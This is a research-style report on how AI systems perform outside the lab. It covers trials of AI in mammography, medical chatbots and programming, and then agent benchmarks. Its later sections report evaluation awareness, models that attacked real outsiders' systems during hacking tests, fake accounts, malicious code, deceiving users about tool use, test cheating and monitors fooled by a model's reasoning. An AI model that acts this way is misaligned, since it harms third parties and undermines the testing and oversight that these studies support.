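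The evidence that AI reduced the number of missed cancers is weaker. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported reading if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The upper end of the interval was just within that limit, but the trial doesn't show that AI-supported reading produces fewer interval cancers.

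Most of the rise in sensitivity came from tumours that would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. With its 82 interval cancers but no extra detections, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of only about 76%. Some of the extra tumours would have grown and been found later in a worse state, so finding them early is a benefit. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily.

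Hernström and colleagues gave reasons to think that many of the extra cancers were clinically important. Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the extra cancers still confined to the milk ducts or glands, about half were of the most aggressive grade, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade. These findings make a benefit to patients likely. Death counts would be stronger evidence, but they aren't among the trial's planned outcomes.

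According to AJMC (2026), Gommers said that the results "potentially justify using AI to ease the substantial pressure on radiologists' workloads". The trial supports the workload claim more firmly than any claim about lives saved.

The laboratory results carried over well for several reasons. Staff take mammograms in a standard position on a cooperative patient and can repeat a poor one, so the conditions are much closer to those in a consular office than in an airport concourse. Lång and colleagues reported that the makers developed the software with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The researchers set the cut-off for the riskiest 1% from scores in the local population. Doing the same could also help with models such as Epic's sepsis score, whose thresholds don't transfer between hospitals.

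The organisers of the Swedish trial had also planned for examinations that the software could not process. Two radiologists read these 342 examinations in the usual way, whereas in Thailand the first patients whose photographs failed had to travel to another clinic. The analysis still counted the 342 examinations in the AI group, so the published results include the software's failures. At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

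The same conditions limit how far the result extends. Sixteen radiologists at a single unit, most with more than five years' experience, read all the images. The images came from one make of machine, and the trial used one company's software. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might see the over-reliance that the trial did not find.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues tested how well chatbots help members of the public assess symptoms, and published the results in Nature Medicine in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) described the design. The researchers gave participants scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, or a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath.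 Each participant had to work out what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department.

The trial had 1,298 participants, all in the UK, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Its ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. When the researchers tested the three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, without participants, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, as The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reported. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. A control group, who could use any other method they liked, such as an ordinary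 internet search, did at least as well.

This loss of about 60 points is larger than the whole gap at Palm Beach, and the model's lack of knowledge explains almost none of it. Suppose people find the condition only if they describe the case well enough, the model names the condition, and they recognize it in the reply. If the model names the condition in 95% of well-described cases, then people complete both of their own steps in only about 35% of cases. This estimate is rough because some people would have known the answer without help.

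According to the University of Oxford's account of the conversations, participants often didn't know which facts the model needed, and slight differences in how they phrased a question produced very different answers. The replies also frequently mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. In the test without participants, the model got the doctors' full description at once, and it didn't matter whether a lay reader could have used the reply.

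Developers sometimes test a chatbot by having a second language model play the user, which costs little and exposes nobody to bad advice. Bean and his colleagues found that these simulated conversations did not predict the failures they saw with real participants. One likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and answers every question fully and clearly, while a worried person leaves things out. A simulation could still catch a chatbot that asks no questions at all, but a good result with simulated users is weak evidence that the chatbot will work with real ones.

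People using chatbots did far worse than the models did on their own (94.9%), and no better than the control group, which had no chatbot. Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". That is true of individual wrong answers, but the comparison between the groups mainly supports the milder conclusion that these chatbots didn't help.

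The participants were also acting as patients. They did not feel the symptoms, had no reason to be afraid, and could not answer questions that the written scenario didn't cover. Face recognition testers would call this a scenario evaluation. Real patients might give the chatbot more information or, if frightened, less. The control group had the same limitations, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute scores.

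The three models are now several generations old, but they already identified 94.9% of the conditions, so better medical knowledge could have closed only about five points of the 60-point gap. Newer models would have to close the rest by asking better questions and giving clearer answers.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) reports a trial by Google researchers in which 802 US adults held 866 conversations in the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some talked to an agent that followed a set procedure. It asked about their medical situation, told them what to expect, helped them list their questions in order of importance and wrote a summary. Others talked to a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both ran on the same language model, so any difference came from the procedure. The agent's conversations fitted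 the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, which was 8.5% higher than the plain chatbot's rate.

This supports the view that how a chatbot conducts a conversation matters separately from what the model knows. It doesn't overturn the Oxford result. Every participant in Google's trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots are better than an internet search. Preparing questions for a doctor is also a safer task than deciding whether to see one. Barr concluded that chatbots can safely help patients prepare, and left the effect on the appointment itself and on patients' health to future studies.

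Barr also found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings of the conversations and the participants' own, so doctors who read the transcripts would not have predicted which conversations patients found useful. This result comes from a newer system than the Oxford study's and agrees with its finding that tests without users poorly predict results with them.

### Experienced programmers

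Programmers know their work well and can usually check an AI system's output, so they should be much better placed than patients to benefit from it. Early experiments suggested large gains. In one, programmers with an AI assistant finished an exercise 56% faster, but the exercise was to write a very simple web server in JavaScript that passed tests they could see. Such code is common in models' training data, and writing it has little in common with maintaining a large program.

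*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI tools on real work, run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers defined each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading products between February and June 2025. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

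Because each task was fixed before the coin flip, a developer couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. The researchers calculated

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The estimate of S also uses the developers' forecasts to correct for task difficulty. The measured S was +19%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. The table applies the measured S and the various estimates to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

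| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at about 0.6, so their error was specific to the effect of the tools.

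Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting for the system, checking its output and showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They also said the tools lacked the unwritten knowledge of a project that developers had built up over years. Coding benchmarks don't measure this checking and repair. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents running by themselves often wrote a working core but left out the documentation, tests or required formatting. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works would not have detected these omissions.

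The trial had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its lower end is close to no effect. The developers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so some might have been slow because they were still learning it. However, Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers with Cursor experience, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six, with the other ten unresolved. They had too little data to show how much any one of them contributed.

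The researchers warned against applying the result to all programming. The developers in the trial knew the code so well that an assistant could add little to their knowledge, while a newcomer or someone starting a small project might gain a lot. The researchers also expected that more reliable AI systems could speed up even these developers, and later data suggest that this has happened.

METR (2026) reported in February on a larger experiment it started in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

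| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR called the data only very weak evidence of the size of the change. The main difficulty was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, and the pay had also fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on a second task while an agent worked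 on the first, which made their time hard to record.

METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, because the missing developers and tasks were those with the most to gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), found some support for this in the same data. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which the developers had forecast a substantial gain. So by late 2025 the forecasts were somewhat useful for identifying the tasks where AI helped most, which were the kind developers had been withholding.

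The slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and should not be quoted as a description of current ones. The finding about self-reports has held up better, since nothing in the later data shows that programmers have become good at judging their own speedup. METR is still cautious about the very high gains that some developers report. Developers' reluctance to give up the tools is good evidence that they value them, but the developers in 2025 also thought the tools were saving them time, when they were actually slower with them.

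Other measures of programming have problems that the fixed tasks of the first trial avoided. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In the first METR trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour of forecast work but took longer to finish. Counts of code therefore exaggerate the gain, but if the same inflation applied at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would still be about 5.4-fold.

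Counting one person's time also leaves out the work that falls on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cited data that the analytics company Faros AI had gathered by May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster. The data did not come from a randomized trial, so other changes in the teams may explain part of the growth. But one would expect such growth if AI speeds up writing code more than checking it. METR's trials could not have detected a shift of work to reviewers, because they recorded only the hours of the developer who did the task.

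## Measuring AI agents on real work

METR's trials timed programmers who used AI tools but still did much of the work themselves. By late 2026 companies were also handing whole tasks to AI agents, systems that work through many steps on their own, running programs and reading the results. Someone still has to judge whether the finished work is good enough, and many benchmarks use an automatic test for this.

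### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to merge into the official version, want repairs to pass tests, but they also want tidy code that follows the project's conventions. METR found that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI agents' repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. If the same share held for a model that scored 60%, only about 30% of its attempts would be fit to merge.

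Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor gets comments and revises, so METR did not conclude that agents were incapable of mergeable work. The halved score is therefore a reasonable estimate for a project that accepts or rejects an agent's first attempt, but it is too low for one where someone sends back comments.

Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, built a benchmark around the maintainers' decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that models had already shown they could write correct code, and that the open question was whether they could write good code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how an earlier version works. Each task gives the agent a copy of a real open-source project and one reported issue, which it tries to fix alone in an isolated computing environment. The result is graded using tests the agent hasn't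 seen and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers correct behaviour, damage to other features, cleanliness and the project's conventions.

Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In the comparison that Anthropic published a month later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. Cognition chose hard issues on purpose, so this score doesn't mean that maintainers would accept half of the changes an agent makes in ordinary work. The score depends on the choice of issues, just as scores in the face recognition tests depended on the choice of pictures.

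FrontierCode grades code changes against a checklist that the maintainer wrote beforehand, instead of having the maintainer review them. The checklist can't catch a fault that nobody foresaw, and it may fail an unusual solution that the maintainer would have accepted in person. The score also leaves out the reviewer's time, which matters to a project that receives many such changes. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". FrontierCode is still a better guide to usable code than a test that checks only behaviour, because it penalises the faults for which maintainers reject work.

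### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents on tasks that the company's own researchers had given them. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

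This is the measure of agents that comes closest to an operational evaluation. The tasks were real, the agents worked inside the organisation that needed the results, and nobody picked the tasks to be hard or easy for a test. But the researchers decided which tasks to hand over, and they presumably learned over the year what agents were good at. The rise from 23% to 46% may therefore reflect both better agents and better delegation. Task selection was also a problem for METR, when programmers held back the tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

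The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that a company gave its agents only the two kinds of task above. If 39% of them were monitoring, the overall success rate would be

0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% = 46%

If the share of monitoring rose to 70%, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. A company that wants to know what agents would do for it should look at the rates for its own kinds of work.

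A completion rate also leaves out the work that failures create. Someone has to notice each failure, and a plausible but wrong result can take longer to find than an obvious breakdown. OpenAI put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Udinmwen also quoted the company's view that humans are "still central to AI development", which is consistent with more than half of the longer tasks still needing a person.

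Controlled tests of the same abilities have their own difficulties. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists two reasons in *Updates on AISI's work* why agents in general might be getting harder to measure. It found that measured ability changes when testers let agents use more computing power, and it found agents cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

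### Evaluation awareness

A face recognition algorithm processes a photograph the same way whether it comes from a test archive or a checkpoint, but a language model can work out from the wording of a task that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves.

Agents have more chances than chatbots to find out that they are being tested, because they can explore their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

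Awareness of being tested matters most in alignment tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured this awareness in three ways with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a task and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. A monitor also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, for statements that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which the researchers define as any reasoning about how somebody might be checking or grading the work.

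| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the record as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 62% to 76% of alignment-test runs | 0.12% |

The first measure shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it did so while working. The model relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. The other two measures miss any recognition that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Asking a model and reading its reasoning can give very different results. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but named alignment as a purpose of the test in 45% of cases when researchers asked afterwards.

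OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test underestimates how often it would misbehave in use. A model may also take harmful actions because it concludes that its surroundings are simulated and nobody real would suffer, in which case the test overestimates the danger.

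### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

In the second kind of error, the model is right about the simulation. A model can also be wrong about it, as in at least two of the four incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and in seven runs Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders.

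In July, Anthropic explained the incidents as mistakes, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The company later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. It had tested the explanation by resampling: restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, often with altered evidence, and comparing what it did. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system.

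Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. The comparison with fresh copies supports this explanation, because those copies had the same abilities and saw the same evidence but had no task to finish. The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was within the scope of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

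In one run, an unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. When resampled from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Anyone who had seen only the original run would have judged the model much more cautious than it was. Running an agent only once on each task can mislead a tester in the same way.

AISI's own incident was similar, except that the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem from unusual data transfers, not from the test's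 results.

In October the institute published a replay of that case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from the summary that an agent writes of its earlier work when the record becomes too long to keep, after adding up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Another program simulated the responses to the model's actions, so the replay could not harm anyone. In a separate run from the same summary, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

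After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the other six models in the comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

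Mythos 5 attacked every time in conditions where a questionnaire would have given it a good score. This is strong evidence against testing an agent's conduct by asking it questions. The gap resembles the one between a verification score and a watch-list search, since in both cases the same system does much better on the easier task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises, and Anthropic built a similar test. The table gives the results for the four models that took both tests.

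| Model | Anthropic: runs with any severely harmful action | AISI: runs in which the model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Both tests rank Mythos 5 worst and Opus 4.8 second worst, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. Neither rate predicts what the model would do in use. The ranking is more reliable, at least for the worst model, as it was for the image classifiers tested on new pictures.

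A low rate can also have different causes. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in AISI's exercises, but when it stopped, the reasons it gave in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles. Models such as Opus 5, which stopped because an attack was harmful or outside the task, give more reason to expect restraint where an attack would be easy.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic has evidence that the reason is better training. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. AISI points out that the newer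 models also recognised alignment tests much more often, and that models that did so generally refrained from attacking.

AISI's caution is justified because Anthropic also used simulations to measure the benefit of training. Replays of the real incidents contain fewer signs of a test, and their results were mixed. At key points in the Mythos 5 record, Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 did so about 23% of the time. In the research model's record, however, Opus 5 almost always carried on.

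Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal any of this. None of them gave the model a task with no permitted solution along with mixed signs of whether the situation was real or simulated. One hint did come from a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which Anthropic had trained with early versions of the exercises on accepting that some tasks are impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs and employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The tests had ranked the two versions correctly, but they were too imprecise for anyone to rely on the difference.

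Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. The incidents support this, since some of the models involved also wrote that real systems were simulations. The advice is sensible for deciding whether a problem exists, but it doesn't help estimate how common the problem is.

### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

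Researchers can use real requests to estimate how common a problem will be and to avoid obvious signs of a test. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, to forecast how often each would occur after release. The same graders later examined the released model's real conversations, so the researchers could check each forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

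The researchers measured the error of a forecast as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast rate ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast rate)

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for something that happened 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. The company's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of these behaviours. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

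The replays were also hard to tell from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

The results for GPT-5.4 were weaker when compared with the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but on average they were no more accurate. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by less than half between the two models, which favours the simple forecast. Of the 11 that had changed by more, the replays were better for eight. They are therefore most useful for spotting changes, which developers most need to know about before a release.

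The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers traced most of the error to the test set-up by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the requests were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the set-up. They estimated that with a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

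Agents are harder to replay, because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, and because an untested model could do real damage on live systems. The researchers used another model to simulate the responses to the agent's actions, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When that model had only basic information, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the model had a copy of the code from the time, the original session, past examples of responses and read-only access to network services.

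Privacy limits who can use the method. OpenAI's study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts are therefore little guide to how the model behaves in a company's private use. Outside researchers have no access to private chat records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined whether public conversations could take their place. With WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent records. Forecasts from the public data still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is useful to an auditor with no other data but too unreliable to decide a release.

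Rare events are a harder limit. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance that a sample of a million contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Even if a sample of a million conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, or 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, and found nothing as severe as the seven runs it already knew about. A random sample of a million of those records would have had only about a one in 70 chance of including any of the seven. In a deliberately difficult exercise, Anthropic found severe misbehaviour in 82% of 150 runs with Mythos 5. Such an exercise can reveal a danger that a sample of ordinary use would almost certainly miss, but it can't show how often the danger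 arises in ordinary use.

The graders are another weak point, because they rely on the model's written reasoning to judge some behaviours. Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. If the same grader makes the same error in a forecast and in the later check on it, the two can agree perfectly and both be too low.

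Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model. Once a new model can do more, people give it tasks that don't appear in those records. The four releases in OpenAI's study were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in what models can do. Their method also regenerates only a single reply, or the last turn of a coding session, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more and more often as the task went on, although the evidence for this had not grown stronger. A test that replays only one turn could easily miss behaviour that takes hours to develop.
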